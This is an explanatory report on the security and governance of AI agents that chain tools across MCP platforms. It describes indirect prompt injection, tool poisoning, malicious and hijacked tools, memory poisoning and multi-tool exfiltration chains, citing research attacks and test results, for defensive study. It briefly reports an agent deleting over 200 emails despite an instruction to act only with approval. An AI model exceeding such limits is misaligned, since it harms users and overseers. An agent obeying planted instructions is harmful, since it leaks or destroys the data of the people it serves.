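# Security and Governance of AI Agents That Chain Tools Across Platforms

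## What is an agent that chains tools across platforms, and who secures it?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. A tool can be almost any function that outside software offers, such as a database query, a web search or a command that sends an email. Each request to a tool is a tool call. A tool chain is a sequence of calls in which later calls use data or state from earlier ones. Many chains cross platforms, which are separately run services, such as an email system or a code host, with their own accounts, permissions and logs.

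Companies use these agents for work that would otherwise require a person to move between several programs. Customer support is a common example. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions support agents that retrieve order data and help with bookings and cancellations, and other agents that analyse a company's customer records to inform its marketing. Making such an agent safe usually falls to AI governance staff and security engineers, two groups whose ordinary work is quite different.

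### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a mailbox or change a file. An agent therefore needs a program around the model, the host, which passes text to the model and acts on what comes back. The two work in a loop:

1. The host assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will read. It contains the company's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of the available tools with a description of each.
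2. The model reads the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it.
3. The host sends the call to the service that runs the tool. The service does the work and returns a result, such as a customer record or an error message.
4. The host adds the result to the context and gives the longer text back to the model, which picks again.

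The loop ends when the model answers without calling a tool, or when the host stops it. Errors do not necessarily end it. If a booking tool rejects a date for being in the past, the host normally passes the error to the model, and the model tries another date.

In ordinary software, a programmer decides the order in which functions run, and anyone can read that order in the code. An agent's model instead picks each step while the agent is running, based on the text in its context. The host keeps adding tool results to that text, so a single result can influence all the reasoning that follows, as Doshi and colleagues point out. A customer record that the agent fetched in its second step is still in the context at the ninth, when the agent may be writing to somebody else.

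### What MCP standardises

Developers could build most of these connections separately for each pair of AI application and outside service, though this would take extra work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives the connections a common form. It has spread fast. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

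An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host creates a separate client, a small connector, for each server it uses. The client first requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives the model this list. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and inputs (a weather tool and "New York", for instance) and passes the result back.

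The July 2026 version of MCP also removed sessions, so every request must be self-contained. For example, a server that manages a shopping basket now returns a basket number, which the model must copy into its next call. The information that links the steps of a tool chain therefore sits in the model's context, alongside all the other text there.

MCP sets the format of the exchange and leaves most of the protection to the people who build servers and hosts. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every server must check its inputs, control access, limit how often callers can use a tool and clean up its outputs. The standard recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The protocol cannot make servers comply, and its maintainers acknowledged in Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles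 at the protocol level".

That leaves a great deal to many separate developers. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,121 MCP servers offering 90,200 tools, written in several programming languages by people who mostly had no reason to coordinate. Each server's developers decide how to handle authentication and what one tool may do with another's output. MCP's authorisation rules are optional, and Zha and colleagues report that many deployments implement only part of them.

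Servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete files (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a host should rely on the labels only when it has reason to trust the server.

### A support agent on four platforms

A hypothetical software company runs a support agent. The agent reads customer email, looks up accounts in a customer database, files issues in a code repository (where engineers keep source code and track faults), posts in team chat and sends replies. The setting is realistic, since six cyber security agencies from five countries used a ticket-handling agent with access to account data as one of their scenarios in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026.

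On each platform the agent holds a credential, some data and some power to act.

| Platform | Credential | Data within reach | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email system | Access token for the support mailbox | Everything that customers write, with attachments | Send replies in the company's name |
| Customer database | Account with read access | Contact details, subscriptions and payment history of all customers | Look up any account |
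| Code host | Access token for the product's repository | Source code and existing issues | Create issues and comment on them |
| Team chat | Access token for a bot account | Messages in the channels the bot has joined | Post messages that staff will read |

An access token is a credential that lets software act on a platform within stated permissions, called scopes. The support agent's token for the code host might have a scope for writing issues but none for changing code. The platform checks that the token is valid and that its scopes cover the request, then carries it out. It cannot check the reason for the request or, with many tokens, tell who is presenting them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal tokens when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly.

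In an ordinary ticket, a customer writes that the product has failed to export reports since Tuesday. The agent reads the message and looks up the sender's account to find which version the customer runs. It files an issue that describes the fault and names the version, posts a link to it in the engineers' channel, and replies to the customer with the issue number. These five calls span four platforms. The database lookup depends on the address in the email, the issue on the database record, and the reply on the issue number from the code host.

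The usual recommendation is to give an agent only the access its current task needs, a principle called least privilege. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), applies this principle to users and also to "processes acting on behalf of users", which is a fair description of an agent. Some violations are easy to spot, such as a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox, both examples from the agencies' guidance.

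The support agent is a harder case because its task changes with every message. Answering a question about an invoice requires only the database, while handling a bug report requires both the database and the code host. If the company sets permissions once, at installation, it has to grant enough access for every kind of message that might arrive, so the agent has more access than it needs for any given message.

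### Instructions and data in one stream

The company's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why this matters by comparing it with an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the data can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with "no inherent distinction between 'data' and 'instruction'".

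Developers can mark which parts of the context are data, and they can train a model to give the company's instructions priority. The NCSC regards both as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. It thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers can eliminate SQL injection.

This allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack is indirect because the attacker needs no access to the agent. Instead of typing into it, as in a direct attack on a chatbot, they can write to the support address, which the company publishes for strangers to use.

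The damage comes from the agent's permissions. A customer cannot query the company's database, but the agent can, so a customer can send an email that steers the agent into fetching another person's record. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In a simple example from the agencies' guidance, the attacker is an employee. A company gives an agent wide access to install security patches, and the employee asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which its permissions allow even though the employee had no right to delete them.

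In older software, a confused deputy was usually a program with a specific flaw that somebody could fix. The NCSC, as quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, advises treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", which makes it more important to limit what the model can do.

### Four partial views

By design, no platform has the information it would need to detect that a chain has gone wrong. MCP's architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, gives each server only the context it needs, and prevents servers from seeing into one another. This separation stops the company that runs the team chat from reading customers' payment histories, which it has no good reason to see.

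The price is that each platform's log covers one step. After the export ticket, the email system has a record of one message read and one sent. The database has a lookup by an authorised account. The code host has a new issue, and the chat service has a post with a link in it. If the email had contained an injected instruction, and the agent had copied another customer's details into the issue, the four logs could look much the same. The code host would have the text of the issue and a valid token, with nothing to show that the text came out of the customer database two steps earlier. (Steps that each platform rightly allows can still add up to a breach.)

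Only the host can observe the whole chain, and whether it keeps a record depends on how the company built it. MCP recommends, but does not require, that clients log their tool calls for audit. Without that record, an investigator has to reconstruct the chain from the separate logs of several services. In a typical deployment, those services may belong to different organisations, as Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*.

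### Governance, security engineering and controls

AI governance means deciding which uses of AI an organisation allows, who is responsible for them and what evidence it must keep. The people who do it tend to come from legal, compliance, privacy and risk departments. They mostly produce documents, such as approvals, an inventory of the AI systems in use and a risk register that lists what could go wrong and who owns each risk. For the support agent, governance staff would approve the use of customer data, name the head of support as the responsible owner, add "discloses one customer's data to another" to the risk register and decide how long the company keeps the agent's logs.

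Security engineering means designing, building and testing systems to withstand attack and error. Security architects, software engineers and the analysts who watch for intrusions do this work. They would create the agent's four accounts, choose the scopes of its tokens, write the checks in the host and set up an alert for, say, a burst of database lookups at night.

With conventional software, governance staff can often approve a system and then leave engineers to secure it, with little contact between the two groups. This is harder with an agent because what it does with its permissions changes from one message to the next. Some organisations have begun to merge the two functions.

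They already share a unit of work, the control, which is a specific safeguard that an organisation can assign to someone, test and audit. The best-known catalogue of controls is NIST SP 800-53, quoted above on least privilege. It sorts controls into 20 families, including access control, audit, incident response and personnel security, and gives each control a short code, such as AC-6 for least privilege. Many controls have enhancements, which are optional additions that make them stricter. For example, one enhancement of AC-6 requires a log entry whenever someone uses a privileged function. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, maintained by FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting cloud services, counts 1,014 active controls and enhancements.

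Many controls leave a value for the organisation to set, which shows how the work is divided. AU-4 requires enough storage for audit records to meet a retention period that the organisation chooses. For the support agent, governance staff would set the period, engineers would provide the storage, and an auditor could compare the two. The catalogue also separates certain jobs. In its discussion of AC-5, separation of duties, NIST advises that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions, so that nobody can misuse a permission and then alter the record of it.

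NIST wrote the catalogue for information systems in general, so a company has to work out for itself what AC-6 requires of a program that chooses its own next step. NIST plans to help with overlays, which are sets of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until an executive order changed the government's terminology in autumn 2026. As of October 20, 2026, the project's page offered an outline for predictive AI and listed both agent overlays as proposals.

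## Why can a chain be unsafe when every tool in it is safe?

Suppose a security team reviews the support agent's tools one at a time. The database tool passes because it returns only records that the agent's account may read, and the email tool passes because it sends only from the company's address. The agent can still look up one customer's payment history and email it to another customer. Neither review would catch this, because the problem lies in the data that moves between the two tools.

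Composition risk is the risk of harm from combining tools that each work as intended. Doshi and colleagues relate it to feature interaction, an older problem in software engineering where features that are safe separately conflict when they run in the same system. Agents make such conflicts harder to foresee because nobody specifies what the model will do with one tool's output before it calls the next.

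### How safe tools combine badly

In the simplest case, one tool reads sensitive data and another sends it out. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example with two tools, a file reader and a program that sends web requests. Each passes its own security check, but an agent that has both can read an internal document and send its contents to an outside server.

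Zha and colleagues found a longer version on a server that lets agents operate a web browser. The agent uses one tool to open a website that an attacker controls, another to click the site's button for choosing a file, and a third to upload a sensitive file from the machine that runs the server. The first two calls appear to change nothing outside the browser, and the third does what an upload tool is meant to do. In the researchers' isolated test, the file arrived at the attacker's address. They reported a flaw of this kind to the vendor of a widely used browser tool. The vendor first ruled it outside the project's security scope, which is understandable because no tool had malfunctioned, but changed how the tool handles file paths about two weeks later.

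Leaks like this can happen without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but reveals the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

Data can also end up in the wrong place without leaving the organisation. Schneider and colleagues imagine an agent with a database tool for confidential records and a planning tool approved only for less sensitive internal data. If the agent passes the records to the planning tool, that tool will hold them without the access controls that confidential data requires.

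A different kind of failure occurs when one tool creates something that a later tool uses without checking. In an example from *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they let text from a stranger's website run as a program on the user's machine.

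Wu and colleagues distinguish two ways one tool call can depend on another. In a direct dependency, the agent copies a value from one tool's result into the next call, as when it passes a web address from the search tool to the download tool. In an indirect dependency, one tool stores something in a file, a database record or a cache, and another tool reads it later. Indirect dependencies are easier to overlook, because a call that runs a file includes the file's name but not where its contents came from.

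Earlier calls can also change what a harmless request will do. *STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, then to free disk space by deleting all ZIP files. All three requests sound like housekeeping, but the last one deletes the only copy of the document.

Finally, an attacker can use one tool to bypass another tool's security check. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that runs commands and another that writes files. The command tool rejects any command containing certain forbidden words, such as the one for deleting files. The attacker can use the file tool to write a script containing a forbidden command, then ask the command tool to run the script. The script runs because the check covers the text of the request but not the contents of the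 script. Whoever wrote the check may have tested it thoroughly against forbidden commands without considering that the server could also write files.

### Why program analysis misses the links

Security engineers have good methods for tracing data through ordinary software. A static analyser examines source code without running it. It can build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and then look for a path from a source, where outside input enters, to a sink, where the program does something risky with that input, such as running a command.

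On the server with the command tool and the file-writing tool, the map has no line between the two because neither calls the other. The connection appears only at run time, when a model or a user calls one and then the other, so even the complete code of both tools does not contain it. Data may also travel outside the code's function calls, through routes such as a file on disk, browser state, a shared database or the conversation itself.

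Zha and colleagues ran three existing scanners (Semgrep, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's mcp-scanner) on 100 MCP servers. As configured for the study, the scanners examined tools one at a time and reported no unsafe chains. A language model that simply read the same code reported eight, six of which proved real.

The alternative is to examine combinations of tools directly, but there are many of them. Order matters, since writing a file and then running it is dangerous in a way that the reverse is not. *n* tools therefore make *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, which is 72 pairs for nine tools and 462 for 22. The agent applications that Wu and colleagues tested had 50 tools on average, and 50 tools make 2,450 pairs. Longer chains are more numerous still, and 22 tools make 9,240 sequences of three different tools and 175,560 sequences of four.

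Most of these sequences make no sense, and a language model can discard many of them quickly and cheaply. On one server with 22 tools, Zha and colleagues spent 0.44 seconds and about 0.04 cents assessing each pair of tools, or under three and a half minutes and 19 cents for all 462 pairs. Determining which remaining chains are dangerous takes much more work.

### What SCAN-MCP found

Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to search for such chains across thousands of servers. It first locates the code behind each tool and uses a language model to summarise where outside data enters and which risky operations the code performs. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, it then uses the model to judge whether the first tool's output or side effects could feed the second or satisfy a condition the second needs.

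Ordinary code assembles the pairs that pass into chains of up to four tools. Each chain must begin with a tool that takes untrusted input, end with one that can affect the server or reach the network, and pass data along at least one link. For each chain that meets these conditions, the model drafts a test with an effect a person could observe, such as a new file appearing, and the chain then counts as a report.

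SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports across the 10,121 servers in the researchers' collection, and 8,422 of them (31%) were about tool chains. Each report is a model's argument that a flaw exists, and most have not been tested. To estimate how many describe real flaws, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by programming language and marketplace. Analysts tried to reproduce all 150 reports about these servers in an isolated virtual machine. They confirmed 105 of the 130 single-tool reports and 19 of the 20 chain reports, or 124 in total. Some of the unconfirmed reports may also describe real flaws, because a few tests needed logins or storage services that the analysts did not have.

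The researchers then ran the final tool from each of the 19 confirmed chains on its own, with the same starting conditions and attacker privileges. The harmful effect occurred in none of the 19 cases. This is the most direct evidence that the danger in these cases came from combining the tools, and that a careful review of the last tool alone could have missed it.

The sample of 20 chain reports is too small and too uneven to apply its 95% confirmation rate to all 8,422 reports and conclude that public MCP servers contain 8,000 unsafe chains. All 19 confirmed chains came from nine servers. None of the 20 reports concerned a server with 50 or more tools, although such servers account for 31% of chain reports in the full collection. Several reports can also describe the same defect. When Zha and colleagues grouped the 8,422 reports by code version, final tool and type of flaw, they got 6,848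 groups.

The analysts confirmed the chain by calling the tools themselves, so they established only that it does harm when something makes those calls in that order. They did not test whether a model would make them.

### What happens with a model in the loop

Wu and colleagues tested this with ChainFuzzer, a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds software many inputs and watches for failures. It starts from tools that can do serious damage, for example by running commands or querying a database, and works backwards to the tools that could supply their inputs. In 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total, it found 199 such tools and 2,388 candidate chains.

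For each candidate, ChainFuzzer writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, runs the agent and compares the calls it made with the intended ones. It revises the request until the agent follows the chain in five out of five runs, which succeeded for 2,213 candidates. It then inserts a test attack and checks for the harmful effect. Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them needed more than one tool. The attack came from the user in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in the other 140.

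In a sample of 200 chains, the agent followed the intended path 27% of the time with the first version of the request and 95% of the time after revision. In a sample of confirmed vulnerabilities, the first version of an attack worked in 18% of trials, partly because the model often refuses openly malicious input, and varied versions worked in 89%. The 302 chains are therefore ones that a persistent tester can get an agent to complete. Some might rarely occur in normal use, but an attacker can be persistent too. Many of the chains must share a final tool, since there are only 199 dangerous tools, so restricting one tool's inputs could sometimes block several chains.

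Li, He and colleagues tested how readily a model takes the last step of a harmful chain. In Sequential Tool Attack Chaining (STAC), the attacker is the user, perhaps someone with a stolen account. The researchers generated 483 cases of two to six steps in which every step except the last looks harmless. They wrote the earlier part of each conversation themselves, including the tool calls and results, then had a second model try up to three times to get the agent to take the final step. The eight models they tested completed the attack in 91.2% of cases on average.

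That figure needs some qualification. All eight models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the researchers used one of them, GPT-4.1, to plan the attacks and judge whether they succeeded. The chain also explains only part of the high success rate. On 390 of the cases, the attack succeeded 72.8% of the time when the attacker requested the final goal directly in a single message and 95.1% of the time with the invented history, a difference of about 22 percentage points.

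The main test also let the attacker see all the data and tools in the simulated environment. The researchers ran a smaller test on live MCP servers, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover everything else. The success rate against GPT-4.1 fell to 35.5% in this test, while an attacker who improvised without a prepared chain succeeded 12.5% of the time. The live test is probably the better guide to an outsider's chances against an agent of that generation, though the comparison covered only 32 tasks.

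The three studies answer different questions, and it is easy to misread one figure as another.

| Study | Test object | Attacker | What counts as a success | Result for chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN-MCP | Code of public MCP servers | Remote user with ordinary access | An analyst reproduces the predicted effect by calling the tools | 19 of 20 sampled reports confirmed |
| ChainFuzzer | 20 complete agent applications | User, or author of outside content | The running agent produces the harmful effect | 302 of 365 vulnerabilities need several tools |
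| STAC | Eight models in prepared scenarios | User | The agent takes the final harmful step | 91.2% on average; 35.5% on live servers |

Chains made up 15% of the confirmed flaws in SCAN-MCP's sample (19 of 124) and 83% of those that ChainFuzzer found. Much of the gap probably comes from what the researchers tested and which flaws they looked for. Most MCP servers offer fewer than ten tools, whereas the agent applications tested with ChainFuzzer averaged 50, which allows far more combinations. Wu and colleagues also designed ChainFuzzer specifically to find chains, while SCAN-MCP counts a broader range of flaws, including some that a single tool can have by itself, such as giving access to too many files. A company can't use either percentage to predict what share of its own agent's weaknesses will involve several tools.

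### Chains that cross servers

The support agent's most worrying chains run from one platform to another, but there is less evidence about these. SCAN-MCP covers only chains within a single server. Zha and colleagues left chains between servers for future work because separate servers can share data through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which makes these chains harder to search for at scale and to reproduce.

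If each of the support agent's four platforms had its own server with ten tools, there would be 360 ordered pairs of tools within servers and 1,200 across servers. Scanning each server separately would skip more than three quarters of the pairs, including the one that links the customer database to outgoing email.

Some other work does span multiple servers. ChainFuzzer covers an application's whole set of tools, and the live STAC test used both a file server and a browser server. Schneider and colleagues cite a study in which attackers extracted data from an agent's memory across MCP servers. None of this work provides a count of cross-server chains comparable to SCAN-MCP's count within servers.

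Combining tools from many suppliers also raises the chance that one of them is hostile. Zha and colleagues assume that every server is honest. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) assume that a developer has unknowingly added a malicious tool to the agent's collection, and examine what it can do to the others. In one example, a YouTube search tool expects a comma-separated list as input. The malicious tool is presented as a way to prepare this list, so the agent calls it just before each search, which lets it replace the search terms. The YouTube tool then correctly carries out a search that the user never asked for.

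The researchers automated this attack against 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular frameworks for building agents. For at least 75% of the tools, they could get the agent to call their malicious tool right before or after the target. Among those, they could collect the target's data in 72% of cases and corrupt its data in 68%. The targets needed no flaw of the usual kind, because the malicious tool worked by inserting itself into the sequence of calls. (How a tool's description can sway a model like this is a subject for the next section.)

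### The lethal trifecta

Few companies will scan every pair of tools before they connect an agent to something new. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a much quicker test. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent all of the following:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
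- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

With all three in place, an indirect prompt injection can make the agent fetch the private data and send it out. The test requires only a list of what the agent can do, not its source code. It also applies across servers, which matters because MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, as Willison points out. The support agent fails the test because it can read the customer database, receives email from strangers and sends replies.

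The outward channel is the hardest of the three to recognise. Any tool that can make a web request can be one, even if it only loads an image or shows the user a link to click. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a case in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. Images in those emails could send data to an outside website when the user opened the emails.

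The trifecta is a sound test for data theft, because an attacker cannot use hidden instructions to steal private data through an agent that really lacks one of the three elements. It works less well for the broader range of harms that tool chains can cause. The table lists what each of the earlier examples requires.

| Example | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel | Does the trifecta cover it? |
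|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agent uploads a local file to an attacker's site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calendar agent reveals a medical appointment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Confidential records reach a planning tool | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent writes a forbidden command to a file and runs it | No | Yes | No | No |
| Malicious tool changes a search | No | Yes | No | No |
| Agent compresses a document, then deletes every copy | No | No | No | No |

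The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with no internet access and no secrets to reveal could still wipe a disk. Willison acknowledged this limit in November 2025, in *New prompt injection papers*, writing that prompt injection can cause "other, even nastier" harms.

He was responding to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which builds on the trifecta. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to "change state or communicate externally". Changing state includes deleting a file or running a program, so the rule can cover the script example if the company counts the server as a sensitive system.

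The rule still has a gap, because it lets an agent combine untrustworthy inputs with the power to change things as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. Willison soon added a note to his post objecting that this combination can do harm by itself. He also saw that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity, which was much of its appeal.

Neither test is meant for accidents. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems its rule does not solve. For example, ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off Script* reports that in February 2026 an agent deleted more than 200 emails belonging to Meta's director of alignment, who had told it to take no action without her approval. In August 2026, Willison described accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems and said he worries more about prompt injection.

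## How do attackers reach an agent through its tools, and can models resist?

To steer the support agent, an attacker has to get text into the model's context. That text can arrive through an email, a tool's description, a server update, a tampered software package or a note the agent saved earlier. Each route requires the attacker to control something different and exploits a different piece of misplaced trust.

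### Content that a tool returns

The easiest way for attackers to reach an agent is indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in content that a legitimate tool later fetches. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the places where attackers can plant these instructions.

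It is a mistake to trust everything that comes through a tool just because the tool itself is trusted. Vetting an email server does not make the emails it delivers safe. Even a company's customer database can contain an attacker's text, because customers may fill in some of its fields themselves. An attacker could put instructions in the "company name" field, and the agent might read them weeks later while answering a routine question about an invoice.

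### Tool names and descriptions

Attackers who can get their own tool installed can also use tool poisoning, which means placing misleading instructions in a tool's name, description or output. The model reads every tool's description before picking one, so a description can do harm even if the agent never calls that tool. *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the description of an unused poisoned tool leads the agent to misuse a more powerful one.

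The model wrongly treats a tool's description as neutral documentation. A company cannot solve this by forbidding descriptions from influencing the model, because influencing it is their purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) likens prompt injection to loading new code into a running program, and notes that tool documentation affects an agent's behaviour by definition.

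*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a malicious tool that steals the agent's context. The tool's code normally cannot see the conversation, so the model has to pass the context to it as an input. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write tool names and descriptions that would make the agent do this. They tested each candidate in a simulation with a user request, some conversation history and three to five legitimate tools. A candidate scored zero if the agent ignored the malicious tool, and between one and two if the agent called it, depending on how closely the inputs matched the target context.

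The resulting descriptions read like product documentation and contain no obvious command. They present the tool as a standard step that needs complete information to work reliably.

The researchers then tested the attack on 200 simulated users not used in training. The agent called the malicious tool for 92% of them when the attack was meant to steal the user's request, 89% when it was meant to steal the conversation history, and 86% when it was meant to steal the list of installed tools. The stolen requests matched the originals almost word for word, but the stolen tool lists were patchier.

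These agents ran on the same model the researchers had used as a practice target. On six other models, including GPT-5.1, the agents called the tool 56% to 85% of the time. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, called it in 22 of 100 cases when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. This was the most realistic test, but it also gave the agent 20 tools to choose from, and Jia and colleagues found that the attack is less effective when there are more competing tools.

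Hu and colleagues studied an attack that leaves the user's task intact. The attacker runs a server that the user has enabled alongside the one needed for the task. In a description on that server, the attacker instructs the agent to finish the user's task and then call a logging tool, passing it the user's request, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer.

The researchers ran 555 tasks on five MCP servers (GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance and the Playwright browser tool) with agents based on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, the agent made the extra call in 63% to 100% of runs. In the other two, GPT-5 produced malformed tool calls and completed no tasks, so its score of zero there does not show that it resisted the attack.

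In 16 of the 18 working combinations, the share of tasks completed changed by less than seven percentage points, so a user judging the agent by its answers would usually have had no reason to suspect anything. The exceptions were GPT-5 on GitHub and Mapbox, where the share fell by about 20 points.

The wording of the description made a large difference. With GPT-4o on GitHub, a bare instruction to use the logging tool worked at most 12% of the time, while the best of the fuller, more official-sounding versions worked 67% of the time. Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack in the commercial products Cursor and Claude Desktop. The attack works only if the host lets the agent call the logging tool without separate approval.

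### Servers that change after approval

A company may review a server once and then use it for years. During that time the operator can rewrite the tool descriptions or the code behind them, and MCP includes a message for announcing that the tool list has changed. To exploit this, an attacker needs control of the server, or of its internet address, at some point after the review. The host then relies on an approval that did not cover the new descriptions or code.

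Servers can also gain capabilities they did not originally declare. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reports that under MCP's 2024 specification, a server lists its capabilities when it connects, and the host has no authoritative source to check the list against. A server that claimed only to supply documents can later ask the host to run prompts through the model.

Some approved server addresses may pass to new owners. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX Security analysed 15,465 MCP servers listed in three public registries. OX sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in finding problems. Of the 5,095 distinct hostnames in its sample, just over 2% (about a hundred) no longer led anywhere, and some of these were available to buy. A buyer could impersonate the server that used to be there, and a company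 that still has the address in its settings might never think to review it again.

OX also found that nearly 16% of the hostnames resolved to places outside the United States, including Russia and China. This could matter a great deal to a company with legal limits on where its data may go, but it is not evidence that the servers are hostile.

In a separate test, OX connected a malicious server to Claude Code running Claude Haiku 3.5. The server requested a harmless file, and the user chose to "always allow" such access. The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another permission prompt. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user has granted that permission. Haiku 3.5 is an old model, and a newer one might well have refused the second request, but the permission would still have allowed it.

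### Compromised suppliers

Sometimes the developer of a server is honest, but the attacker controls something the developer or the customer depends on, such as a code library, a maintainer's account or a marketplace listing. The customer trusts the package because its name is familiar.

Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and identified four ways for malicious code to reach users: packages whose names nearly match real ones, tampered dependencies, tutorials that link to malicious repositories, and marketplaces with little vetting. They report that 73% of the guides told readers to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity.

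A compromised server is an ordinary program. If it inherits the agent's access to files, it can read stored data directly once the agent calls it, as Jia and colleagues point out. Resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the server does not have to fool the model. The usual defences for software supply chains apply, such as signed packages and sandboxes that limit what a program can reach.

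### Stored memory

Many agents save information between sessions, such as a user's preferences or summaries of earlier conversations, and load it into the context when it seems relevant. An attacker can poison this memory by controlling just one piece of content that the agent saves, because the agent from then on treats the attacker's text as its own notes.

Suppose a customer's email causes the support agent to save a note in its memory that an outside address should receive copies of all billing correspondence. The note would remain even if the company deleted the email. If the agent keeps one memory for all customers, the note could also affect customers who have never dealt with the attacker. Natanzi and Tang list this kind of contamination between users among the typical weaknesses of memory systems.

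Memory also allows an attack to take effect in a later session. An investigator who examines the session in which the agent misdirected an invoice may find no malicious content except a note in the agent's own words.

### How OWASP classifies these routes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit community whose lists of common software risks many security teams use as a baseline. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its list for agents in December 2025, with ten categories numbered ASI01 to ASI10. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025). The list therefore reflects expert judgement, informed by real incidents, rather than a count of how often each problem occurs.

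Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the three categories that cover most of the entry points. Agent goal hijack (ASI01) means redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) include compromised or tampered tools, registries and update channels. Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) means corrupting stored context to influence the agent's later actions.

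| Entry point | What the attacker must control | Misplaced trust | Closest OWASP category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content a tool returns | Text that an honest tool will fetch | A vetted tool returns safe text | ASI01 |
| Tool names and descriptions | A tool that somebody installs | A description only documents the tool | ASI04, leading to ASI01 |
| Server that changes after approval | The server or its address after the review | The old approval still applies | ASI04 |
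| Compromised supplier | A package, account or listing | The name guarantees the contents | ASI04 |
| Stored memory | One item that the agent saves | The agent's notes are its own | ASI06 |

A single attack can fall into several categories. An email that plants a false note in an agent's memory and later causes the agent to send out an invoice involves ASI01, ASI06 and ASI02 (tool misuse and exploitation), which covers the unsafe chaining of legitimate tools. A company that files the incident under only one category might fix the memory and leave the email route open.

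Another category, human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09), concerns the person who approves the agent's actions. An agent influenced by an attacker's text can give its user a confident, plausible explanation for a harmful step, so requiring approval protects the user less than it seems. The rest of the list covers abuse of identities and privileges, unexpected code execution, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents.

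### Weaknesses in the protocol

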